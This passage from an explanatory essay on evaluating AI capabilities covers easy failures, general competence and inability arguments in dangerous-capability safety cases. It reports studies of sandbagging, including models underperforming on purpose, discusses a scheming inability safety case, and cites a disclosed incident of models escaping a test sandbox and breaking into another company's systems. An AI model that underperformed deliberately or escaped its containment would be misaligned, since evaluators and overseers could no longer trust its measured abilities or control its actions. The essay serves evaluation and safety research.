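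Results obtained with tools are harder to interpret. ARC Prize also tested Astra while letting it write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes and others to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, partly because the people it tested had no such tools. But Astra wrote the programs itself, so the results are good evidence that it could turn a game's rules into a working solver, though weaker evidence that it could plan the same moves without running a program.

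An evaluator can ask which part of the task the help covers. A calculator does the multiplication in a word problem, but the model still has to know which numbers to multiply. In a test of understanding word problems, the calculator removes a difficulty that the test isn't meant to measure, but in a test of arithmetic it does the very work being tested. A hint to "multiply the classrooms by the students" supplies the understanding and leaves the arithmetic to the model. As a control, the evaluator can give the same help to a model known to lack the ability. If that model also passes, the help probably supplied the ability.

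### Refusal and sandbagging

When a model refuses to attempt an item, marking software that checks only for the right answer counts the refusal as a failure, even if the model could have answered. Evaluators can usually find refusals by reading the responses, and should record them separately from wrong answers.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, is harder to recognise because it can look like an honest mistake. Clinical psychologists have a similar problem with people who may exaggerate an impairment, for example to claim compensation. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, explains how their "symptom validity tests" work and tries the idea on language models.

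In one kind of test for feigned memory loss, a person sees a series of pictures and then picks the familiar one from each of 50 pairs. Someone who remembers nothing should get about 25 right by guessing. Guessing produces 15 or fewer correct answers only about once in 300 tests, so a score that low suggests that the person recognised many of the pictures and deliberately chose the wrong ones. But few people who feign impairment score below chance, so someone who doesn't may still be feigning. Clinicians therefore combine several tests.

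Clinicians also look at the difficulty of the items a person fails. Someone with a real impairment should usually do worse as the items get harder, so failing easy items while passing hard ones is a sign that the impairment may not be real. B's pattern is an extreme example.

Solving hard items while failing easy ones is weaker evidence of deception in a model than in a person. Clinicians know which items are easy for people from testing other people, but those items may not be easy for models. Ranking the items by their difficulty for models avoids part of this problem, and the person-fit statistic l_z can then measure how improbable the pattern is. But the same pattern can occur when a model guesses or has memorised the answers to hard items, or when the easy items are faulty.

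B's two failures are also too few for a below-chance test. If the easy items have four options each, someone who guesses fails both 56% of the time. B would have to fail 17 such items in a row to get a result that guessing produces less than 1% of the time.

Cacioli gave three small open models 500 questions in each of four subjects and told them to underperform. Each question had ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. The lowest of the 12 scores was 15.6%, so none fell below chance. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. The third did worse than usual, but its answers didn't show the consistent avoidance of correct options that the clinical test is designed to detect.

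Two of the models could avoid correct answers when told to pick the least likely option, and one then scored as low as 2.4%. The usual instruction to underperform didn't produce that behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that a score above chance is poor evidence of honest effort, though larger models may respond differently, and below-chance tests may still be useful for them.

A score below chance doesn't prove sandbagging. Vendrow and colleagues asked models which of two events happened second, and three models chose the earlier one more than 85% of the time. They therefore scored far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. One of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, stated which event came first and then gave that event as its answer. This looks more like a consistent misreading of the question than an attempt to appear weak.

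Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is still a realistic concern. Cacioli cites studies in which leading models underperformed selectively when told to, and some did so without direct instruction. In other research, adding random noise to a model recovered abilities it had been hiding. Mowshowitz lists sandbagging among the problems to watch for in GPT-6.2 Astra, but doesn't estimate how often it occurs.

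### Checks that separate the causes

An evaluator can investigate an easy failure in the following order:

1. **Check the item.** Have people answer it without seeing the key or the models' results. If they disagree with the key or with each other, correct the item or remove it for every model.
2. **Read the response.** Look for a refusal, an answer that was cut off, or a correct answer that the marking software failed to recognise, such as "five" when the key says "5".
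3. **Repeat the item under the same conditions.** If the results vary, report the success rate instead of a single pass or failure.
4. **Change one condition at a time.** Allow written working, a different format, more memory or a tool, and record which part of the task each change performs.
5. **Use new items that need the same ability.** If the model passes most of them, the original failure probably came from something specific to that item.
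6. **Look for signs of deliberate underperformance.** Compare the results with earlier ones, with related tasks, and with what the model does when it has no apparent reason to hold back.

The first two checks come early because they take little effort and because the later ones can mislead without them. If an item's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong on all 20 repetitions, which looks like a stable lack of ability. Sandbagging can also produce stable failures in the third, fourth and fifth checks, so an evaluator with good reason to suspect it can't conclude much from those failures.

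Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer to the bus problem passes the first two checks, since the correct answer, 737, and the model's answer, 738, are both clear. Its written working shows that it could divide, and it made the rounding mistake on only a fifth of the similar problems with prime answers. The failure is therefore evidence that the model does one step unreliably, not that it can't solve such problems.

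The tangled loops are stronger evidence of a missing ability. People agreed with the answer key, and the models failed all five questions at their highest reasoning settings. On Zhang and colleagues' test as a whole, coding agents did much better than models without tools but remained far below people. Repeating the loop questions and trying new ones would show how stable the failure is. Until someone finds a condition under which the models succeed without a tool that counts for them, it is reasonable to conclude that they can't reliably count tangled loops on their own.

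## General competence: one ability or an uneven profile

Some mixed results remain after every check. Claude Fable 5 solved most of the hardest FrontierMath problems, but no model in the same test, including Fable 5, could count tangled loops in a picture. If both results are real, the evaluator has to decide what "generally competent" would mean for such a model.

General competence could mean that a model has a high level of a single ability that affects all its results. It could also mean that the model has many separate abilities, all of them high, or that it succeeds reliably on everything up to some level of difficulty.

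### A common factor across models

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability explained this. Researchers now look for the same pattern in AI models with factor analysis and a related method, principal component analysis. They rescale the scores so that every benchmark has the same average and spread, then find the weighted total that best reproduces the differences between models. With ten benchmarks, this total would capture little more than a tenth of the variation if scores on different benchmarks were unrelated, and all of it if the models differed in exactly the same way on every benchmark.

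Real results are much closer to the second case. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed the scores of 96 configurations of recent models on 12 benchmarks and found that the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found 90% for 19 older models and five benchmarks, and gives 40% to 60% as the usual range for tests of people.

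The Epoch Capabilities Index depends on this pattern. It places models on one scale using 41 benchmarks, though any given model has been tested on fewer than half of them. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles item response theory, with each benchmark treated as a single item. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured only about half the variation in the index's data, which include tests of vision and computer use. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores. Zhu used a complete table and left out the only benchmark with pictures, which probably made the common factor look stronger.

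The factor partly reflects when models were released. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so any collection that spans several years will show strong correlations. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in models' scores on the main factor. When Zhu removed the trend over time from each benchmark, this factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

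A model's average score on some benchmarks still predicts much of its performance on others. Zhu hid the results of one benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other 11. For four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or long tasks with tools, the average on the other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in scores, while three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors lost this advantage when Zhu used a different prediction method, which was less accurate overall.

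### Why a strong common factor doesn't make skills even

Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% in mathematics and 30%, 20% and 10% at counting loops. Their order and the gaps between them are the same on both tests, so one factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet each model scores 60 points lower at counting loops. Factor analysis doesn't show this weakness because it rescales the benchmarks, which removes the average score on each. Fable 5's results are therefore compatible with a common factor of any strength.

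An individual model's score can also differ from what the factor predicts. If the factor explains 79% of the variance in scores on a benchmark, the prediction errors have a standard deviation √0.21, or about 0.46, times that of the scores. About a third of models would then differ from their predicted scores by more than 0.46 standard deviations.

The number of factors can also depend on who takes the tests. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), added nine groups of people to the data, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, and a single scale can't produce both orders of difficulty. A model with four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than one with a single ability.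 In the four-ability version, the leading AI models ranked above every human group in scientific knowledge, but below every group except average adults in abstract puzzles.

The four abilities are less certain than that contrast. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, so the researchers had to make assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average adults at everything. Even then, the positions of the human groups were somewhat different in four of the ten runs of the analysis.

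### Ability as a profile

In factor analysis, researchers start from scores and then have to work out what the factors mean. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, started from the test items instead. Their method, ADeLe, rates how much each item demands of the test-taker on 18 scales. Eleven cover thinking skills such as logical reasoning, attention, and working out what other people believe, five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two measure how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to a top category of 5 or above.

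Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o use written guidelines to rate the demands of 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. Its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people on a sample of the items. The researchers then gave the items to 15 models and drew a characteristic curve for each model on each scale, plotting its success rate against the level of that demand. To keep other demands from distorting a curve, they used only items on which no other demand was higher than the one being plotted.

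A model's ability on a scale is roughly the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should answer about half of the items at that level correctly, and more of the easier ones. Unlike an estimate from item response theory, this number doesn't depend on which other models were tested.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that has four abilities, (1, 2, 4, 2), and an item with four demands, (0, 4, 1, 0):

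| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Item's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Ability minus demand | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The method predicts that the model will probably fail, because the item demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. If each extra level of demand lowered the log odds of success by 1, the model would still have about a 12% chance of passing. The averages alone would suggest that it passes, because the model's average ability exceeds the item's average demand.

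An item can look easy because people hardly notice the one high demand it makes. In a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne then moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Most adults find this trivial, but Zhou and colleagues suggest that it may rate a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for reasoning about quantities. A model could therefore fail it and still solve algebra problems that look much harder. Model B's failure on item 1 could have the same explanation. If so, claim 2, that whoever can do the hard items can do the easy ones, is false of B.

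The example assumes that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. That isn't always true, since a model that is bad at mental arithmetic may be able to write a program to do the calculation. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried both assumptions, and its analysis reached a stable answer only when it assumed that strengths could compensate for weaknesses. But the analysis used scores for whole benchmarks, which mix items with very different demands, so little can be inferred from it about any single item.

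To test whether the ratings predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each model on the 18 demands and a measure of how hard the item is to guess. When given one item that the model had passed and one that it had failed, the classifier gave the passed item the higher chance of success in 84% of pairs on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% for kinds of task absent from its training data and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones, although training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor and training the simple classifier took four seconds.

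These are good results for predicting single items, but getting one pair in four wrong on a new benchmark is too much error for a high-stakes decision. Accuracy fell most for reasoning models, partly because the collection had too few items that were hard for them. ADeLe's first version also covers only text, so it has no scale for the ability needed to count loops in a picture.

The profiles show that different changes to a model raise different abilities. Knowledge rose mainly with model size. Training a model to reason step by step raised its logical and quantitative abilities, and apparently its understanding of other minds, though only about 300 items tested that.

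### Generality as a separate quantity

Two models can have the same average ability but differ in how predictable they are. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues therefore separate capability from generality in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021). Capability is how much a model can do in total, and generality is how its successes are distributed over difficulty. A model with high generality succeeds at nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and fails at nearly everything beyond it.

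Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, use calculators to explain the idea. A pocket calculator that fails only on numbers too long for its display is still a general multiplier, but one that could multiply only even numbers would not be, even if it could handle very long ones.

The measure of generality is 1 divided by the spread of the characteristic curve. To find the spread, treat each drop in the curve as a point where some of the model's failures begin, and take the standard deviation of those points. If ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, this gives

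capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread² = 2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − (capability)²

Suppose two invented models, C and D, take a test with five levels of difficulty, each one unit wide, and would fail anything harder:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Model D | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 50% | 2.1 | 0.5 |

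Half of C's drop comes at the start of level 3 and half at the end, so the drops lie 0.5 on either side of their average. D loses 30% at the start, 10% at each step, and the last 30% at the end, which makes its spread about four times as large. Both models have a capability of 2.5, so a leaderboard would rank them equal, but a user with only level 1 tasks would do better with C and one with only level 5 tasks with D.

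On the five-item test, the same calculation gives Model A (11100) a spread of 0 and therefore unlimited generality. Model B (00111) has the same capability, 3, but a spread of 3.5 and a generality of 0.3. The measure thus reflects B's unusual pattern of successes and failures, which the total score misses.

An earlier formula, from Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, doesn't distinguish A from B. It adds up the variance of a model's results within each level of difficulty and takes the inverse of the total. This works for C and D, which get 4.0 and 0.9. But A and B both get infinite generality, because each took only one item per level and a single result can't vary. A model scores high when its results are consistent within each level, even if it fails the easy levels and passes the hard ones.

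Like a Guttman error, low generality can come from the difficulty scale. B's generality would be unlimited if the order of the items were reversed. The measure also doesn't show why D fails 30% of the easiest items. D might fail any of them at random, or it might always fail the same 30%, such as every question about pictures. Repeating the items would distinguish these cases.

### Whether evaluation needs only generality

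Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence. In their view, tests of intelligence rest on three assumptions: that a good system does well across many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks represents what matters, and that a real inner property explains success. They argue that evaluation needs only the first assumption.

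Their main argument is that a mean gives models like C and D the same score, so it can't predict what will happen when the mix of difficulties changes. On a test with only levels 1 and 2, C would score 100% and D 65%. To predict such results, an evaluator needs the shape of the curve as well as its average height.

That is a good argument against relying on the mean, but it doesn't show that generality is enough on its own. A model that is perfect up to level 2 and one that is perfect up to level 5 both have unlimited generality, but the second can do far more. An evaluator needs to know both where the curve falls and how sharply it falls.

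Dhar and colleagues also use "generality" in two senses. They first define it as a model's average performance over all tasks, which would make C and D equally general, and later as the inverse of the curve's spread, which would not. Their formula for the spread also measures how widely a model's successes are scattered instead of where its failures begin. A model that is perfect up to difficulty c has a squared spread of c³/12. A model that is perfect up to level 2 therefore gets a generality of 1.2, while one that is perfect up to level 5 gets only 0.3, although it can do everything the weaker model can. Measuring the spread of the curve's drops avoids this, since both models then have a spread of 0.

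Their approach also requires somebody to decide which tasks count, how often each occurs and how difficult it is, and different choices will give the same model a different generality. As for the inner property, Krakauer distinguishes between a common factor as a statistical summary and as a cause. Zhu's results support the summary, since one number predicted most of the variation on benchmarks that weren't used to calculate it, but they don't show that a single thing inside the models produces the common factor.

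### Where uneven abilities may come from

Epoch AI describes two ways a strong common factor could arise. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but one would expect gaps in the abilities developers had not worked on only if the world were contingent.

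Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent account in the second component of its data, though that component was only borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks with tools and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, and Anthropic had concentrated on programming. Claude Fable 5 has since led GPT-5.5 on the hardest FrontierMath problems, so the weakness in mathematics did not last. The improvement fits the contingent account if Anthropic worked on mathematics in the meantime, and the deep account if it didn't.

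**Checkable tasks.** Developers can train a model by letting it attempt a problem many times and rewarding the correct attempts. This is easiest when software can check the answer, as with a formal proof or a computer program that has tests. It is much harder for a task such as giving useful advice, where people may disagree about what counts as success. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This kind of training would help explain such a gap, but it can't explain all unevenness, because models can also fail at tasks that are easy to check, such as counting the loops in a picture. Being easy to check helps only if developers include the task, or something close to it, in the training.

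Mineault, Griffiths and Escola argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) that models are weak where their training data are thin. Text records what people concluded but seldom how they noticed a mistake or decided to change their approach, so models have little data for learning those skills. In one example, leading models of late 2025 had to write a web application for practising three chess endings. They wrote hundreds of lines of working code but often included impossible positions, such as one with White to move and Black already in check. The program had already loaded a chess library that could have caught the error. The example fits the theory, but a better test would be to add training data about how people check their work and see whether these mistakes become rarer.

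A model may also learn only as much of an easy skill as a harder task requires. In October 2026, Tsiokos tested this in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* with small neural networks and an artificial game. On each turn, the network is shown four weights spread over five slots and has to predict what kind of board will come next. The right prediction depends on the total weight in slot 1 and on what happened in earlier turns, but not on the totals in the other four slots.

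The networks predicted almost perfectly on average. Tsiokos then trained a simple classifier to read the totals from a network's internal state. It recovered the total for slot 1 97% to 98% of the time, but the other totals only 5% to 10% of the time. The networks had learned to add where the prediction required it and had kept little information about the other totals. Even for slot 1, they tended to misjudge boards whose total was close to a cutoff, and on some specially constructed sequences their probabilities were wrong by about 25 percentage points.

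This suggests how claim 2 could fail even when the easy task seems to be part of the hard one. A person who could add up slot 1 could also add up slot 3, so an evaluator who saw the successful predictions would expect the network to add up both. However, partial learning didn't explain every error, because some remained when Tsiokos gave the networks the exact totals. The networks were tiny, and nobody has shown that large language models fail for the same reason.

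Gans explains mathematically why unevenness might persist as AI models grow. In his account, an AI model has the right answers at points scattered at random along a line of tasks, averaging λ points per unit of length, and estimates the answers in between. Its expected squared error is zero at the known points, peaks in the middle of each gap, and averages X/6 over a gap of length X.

The average gap is 1/λ. But as in Gans's bridge example, a random task is more likely to fall in a long gap, so the gap around a task averages 2/λ. The expected squared error on a task is therefore 1/(3λ), twice what the average gap would suggest. If a larger model has twice as many known points, all these quantities halve but the ratio of two stays the same, so users see fewer and smaller errors in the same uneven pattern.

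This depends on the new points falling at random. Developers who look for a model's failures and train on them would fill the longest gaps first, making the pattern more even.

### Whether unevenness shrinks as models improve

Mineault and colleagues compared models' time horizons, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. The 50% horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, a 240-fold increase. The 80% horizon stayed about a fifth as long throughout. Mythos therefore completes about half of 16-hour tasks but still fails about one in five three-hour tasks.

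That is close to what Gans's account predicts. Errors on tasks of any given length have become much rarer, while the shape of the curve has hardly changed. Mineault and colleagues regard the shape as a weakness compared with people, whose ratio is 0.04. But a lower ratio means that success declines more gradually as tasks get longer. On Hernández-Orallo's measure, with task length on a logarithmic scale, people would therefore be less general than the models. People's advantage is that they keep some chance of success on tasks far longer than those they usually complete.

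Scores on separate abilities are more encouraging. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, with up to 10 points for each. GPT-4 got 27 points and GPT-5 got 57. GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities, including vision and reasoning about new problems, while GPT-5 scored zero only on storing new long-term memories. Measured in points, GPT-5's profile was slightly less even, as the standard deviation across the ten abilities rose from 2.7 to 3.1. Relative to the average score, it was more even, as the standard deviation fell from about 100% of the average to 55%.

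Krakauer found that the common factor's share of the variation fell from 92% for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for models released from late 2024. This is very weak evidence that models have become more specialised, because the later group had only four models on four benchmarks, and random scores for a group that small would give a share of about 60% on average.

Some gaps have closed quickly. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimated in August 2026 that models would match human experts on abstract puzzles by spring 2027. Weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99% on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar puzzle games when it could keep its reasoning between moves. The estimate did not cover these games, but the score suggests that models may match experts sooner than the lab estimated.

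New failures also keep appearing, but this is weaker evidence of lasting unevenness than it seems. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract attention. Researchers who look for tasks that models still can't do will find some even while the total number of weaknesses falls. A fairer test would give each new generation of models the same broad set of tasks, fixed in advance and including many not chosen for being hard for AI.

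## Dangerous capability thresholds: ruling a capability in or out

A developer whose model fails tests for dangerous abilities still has to explain why those failures make the model safe to release. The usual explanation is an inability argument:

1. The harmful task requires certain simpler tasks.
2. The model fails the simpler tasks, even under good elicitation.
3. Therefore the model can't do the harmful task.

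Evaluators use simpler "proxy" tasks because attempting the harmful task itself would be dangerous. Often, their only reason to think that a model that fails the proxy can't do the harmful task is claim 2, that being able to do the hard items means being able to do the easy ones. This inference may be wrong for models like Model B, which failed the two easiest items on its test but passed the three hardest.

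*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could rule out a dangerous capability as part of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. A red team acts as the attacker, lists ways to cause harm with the model and designs proxy tasks for them. The model has to fail these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of how to do them. The developer also has to show that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability, that the model won't acquire it after release, and that real attackers aren't much better than the red team at finding ways to cause harm.

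Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, apply the argument to cyberattacks and recommend testing at least the easiest ways of causing harm. UK AISI, the British government institute that helped write the template, explains in its post *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that a system that can't do the easiest risky actions is "very likely to be incapable of more difficult actions". This is claim 2 again, and an evaluator needs evidence that it holds for the model under test.

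### Whether the harm requires the simpler task

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists assumptions that developers should state and defend when they argue from evaluations. One is that a model can't do the dangerous task unless it can do the proxy task. If the model could cause the harm in some other way, its failure at the proxy task doesn't show that it is safe.

A proxy that is a step in the harmful task meets this condition, at least for that way of carrying out the task. Goemans and colleagues also accept proxies that only predict success at the steps that matter. Such predictions are less reliable for a model that solves research mathematics but can't count loops in a picture than for people.

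It is hard to establish that an ability is necessary for severe harm, as Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows. DeepMind argued that a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and could act covertly as well as the most skilled people. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, concluded that DeepMind had not established the need for such stealth. One of their counterexamples is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. Ordinary controls failed to stop the update even though nobody hid anything. The crash shows that severe harm doesn't always require stealth, but it was an accident, so it provides little evidence of how often a deliberate attempt would get past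 the same controls.

Even when a step is necessary, someone other than the model may be able to do it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the path to a harmful outcome to a ladder. A novice, a criminal organisation and a state each start with different rungs already in place, such as expertise, money or equipment, and AI may add some of the missing ones. Evaluators worried about misuse should therefore test whether the model can supply what a particular attacker lacks.

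### Whether the failures show inability

A model can fail a proxy test because of a faulty item, a restrictive format, a refusal or sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example of how much evaluators can miss. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

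They conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly states that current tests generally can't yet rule out a given harmful capability.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that evaluations can't prove an upper bound on a model's capabilities. But failures are still evidence that a model lacks a capability, and stronger evidence when the model has had tools, fine-tuning and many new versions of the task. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that, for misuse, evaluators need only consider what attackers could elicit. Evaluators may have an advantage there if they can fine-tune the model and attackers can't. That advantage doesn't help with a model that acts on its own and may use abilities that no person has found a way to elicit.

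Barrett and colleagues assessed how far DeepMind's test results supported its conclusions. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini didn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack such stealth in actual use.

Developers can make an inability argument more cautious by showing a margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing easier versions of the dangerous task to see how far below the dangerous level the model starts to fail. UK AISI adds that confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the threshold. Both suggestions work well if the model's success declines steadily with difficulty. But if a model fails at difficulty level 2 and succeeds at level 4, measuring the margin from its first failure makes it look much larger than it is.

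### From hard successes to real danger

Concluding that a model is dangerous because it passed hard test items also takes several steps. The model must have the ability those items require, that ability must work outside the test, and some attacker must lack it but have everything else the harm requires.

Barnett and Thiergart write that success at a task "conclusively establishes" the capability, but one success on a test is weaker evidence than that, because the model may have memorised the answer or used a shortcut. An evaluator can make the evidence much stronger by repeating the test with new items.

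It is harder to know whether the ability carries over to the real task. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. But in a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed a multistage task. The two studies used different tasks, so they can't show where the benefit was lost, and newer models may help more. Still, these results are a reason for evaluators not to treat success at writing a plan as success at carrying it out.

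Sometimes a real event makes this inference unnecessary. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. That rules in the ability to break into at least one real company's systems. If the same models failed easier cybersecurity items, those failures would be evidence about their reliability but wouldn't rule that ability out.

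### What each mistake costs

An evaluator can wrongly rule a dangerous capability in or wrongly rule it out. Wrongly ruling it out leaves a dangerous model with ordinary safeguards, and the resulting harm may be impossible to reverse. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer can't effectively withdraw an open model, because other people can keep and share copies.

If a developer wrongly judges a model dangerous, the resulting safeguards restrict legitimate users for no benefit. They can also weaken security, because defenders use many of the same abilities as attackers. After the break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. But the developer can usually relax the safeguards later.

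A simple calculation shows how this difference affects the evidence required. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the loss if a dangerous model has only ordinary safeguards, and C the cost of strict safeguards on a harmless one. If strict safeguards would prevent the harm, they have the lower expected cost when

pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + L).

If L equals C, the cutoff is 50%. If L is 99 times C, the cutoff is 1%, so the developer should use strict safeguards unless it is more than 99% sure that the model is harmless.

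Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% probability that the model is dangerous. Harmless models always fail the proxy tasks, while dangerous ones pass 90% of the time. If the model fails, the probability that it is dangerous falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) = 2.4%.

This is a large drop, but 2.4% is still above the 1% cutoff. To get below it, the tests would have to catch about 96% of dangerous models. That is especially difficult if a model can be dangerous and still fail tasks that look easier.

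Suppose a dangerous model passes a hard item 50% of the time, and a harmless one passes it 5% of the time through memory or luck. If the evaluator starts with a 20% probability that the model is dangerous, a pass raises it to 71%. Calling the model dangerous would still be wrong 29% of the time, but the case for strict safeguards is already strong enough that the developer can be justified in using them before anyone has ruled the capability in.

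*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues generally that the evidence required should depend on how severe and reversible an error would be and what alternatives exist. It adds that people can sometimes justify acting without narrowing the possible explanations to one. An evaluator who can't tell whether B memorised the hard items may still have enough evidence to recommend precautions.

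Real probabilities are much harder to obtain than these invented ones. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined an inability argument about cyber misuse and found it difficult to put a number on confidence in the conclusion. The calculation shows which way a decision should shift when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, but it can't give the cutoff for a real model.

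### Reading a capability level from an uneven curve

Many safety policies require a capability level instead of a probability. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, describes one way to determine that level. Evaluators group the tasks by difficulty, run each task several times and plot the success rate at each difficulty. They choose a rate in advance, such as 10%, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses that rate.

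Irregular expects a curve that starts near 100%, never rises and ends near zero, so it normally crosses 10% only once. METR's time horizon depends on a similar assumption. Under Nguyen and Fithian's definition, success has to fall steadily as tasks get longer, because otherwise more than one task length could correspond to a 50% success rate.

An invented model has the following results:

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
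|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 8% | 60% | 12% | 0% |

The curve falls below 10% just before level 2, rises above it just after level 2, and falls below it again between levels 4 and 5. An evaluator would put the model at about level 2 using the first crossing, or a little above level 4 using the last. If the developer requires stronger safeguards from level 3, the model would need them only if the evaluator uses the last crossing.

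The evaluator could also smooth the curve so that it never rises. Averaging the results at levels 2 and 3 gives 34% for both, so the smoothed curve crosses 10% only once, a little above level 4. This produces a single answer by assuming the dip isn't real.

Some of the crossings may be due to chance. If the evaluator made 50 attempts at each level, 8% is four successes and 12% is six. The 95% intervals are about 3% to 19% and 6% to 24%, so either true rate could be on the other side of 10%. But chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 90% to 8% followed by a rise to 60%.

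The evaluator therefore has to find out what is different about level 2. If the level 3 tasks include the steps needed at level 2, the model can probably do those steps, and something may be wrong with the level 2 test. If level 2 requires a separate skill, the model may really lack it. The tasks may also have been assigned to the wrong levels. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes the company's difficulty score for cybersecurity challenges as a framework for judgement, not an objective score. *Introducing SOLVE+* warns that challenges with similar overall scores can require very different skills, and recommends looking at the scores for individual capabilities.

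Until the evaluator knows the cause, it is safer to base safeguards on the last crossing, because wrongly judging a model safe usually does more harm than wrongly judging it dangerous. The first crossing is more useful to a user who needs reliable work at every level up to 3. The developer should choose which crossing to use before seeing the results, since otherwise it could pick the one that lets it release the model.

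### One weak step in a ten-step task

Suppose a harmful task has ten steps, all of them necessary. A model succeeds at nine of them 95% of the time and at the other one 5% of the time. If its results at different steps are independent, its chance of completing the task alone is

0.95⁹ × 0.05 = 3.2%.

If one person with the skill for the weak step does it, the chance of success rises about 20-fold, to 0.95⁹, or 63%.

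Extra attempts also help if the model or its user can tell when a step has worked and can retry it without penalty. If the model gets through the weak step 5% of the time, five independent attempts raise its chance to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. It almost always gets through the other steps, so its chance of completing the whole task is also about 23%.

The table compares this uneven model with an even one that has an 86% chance of success at each step. Both have the same average success rate per step.

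| Conditions | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, one attempt per step | 3% | 22% |
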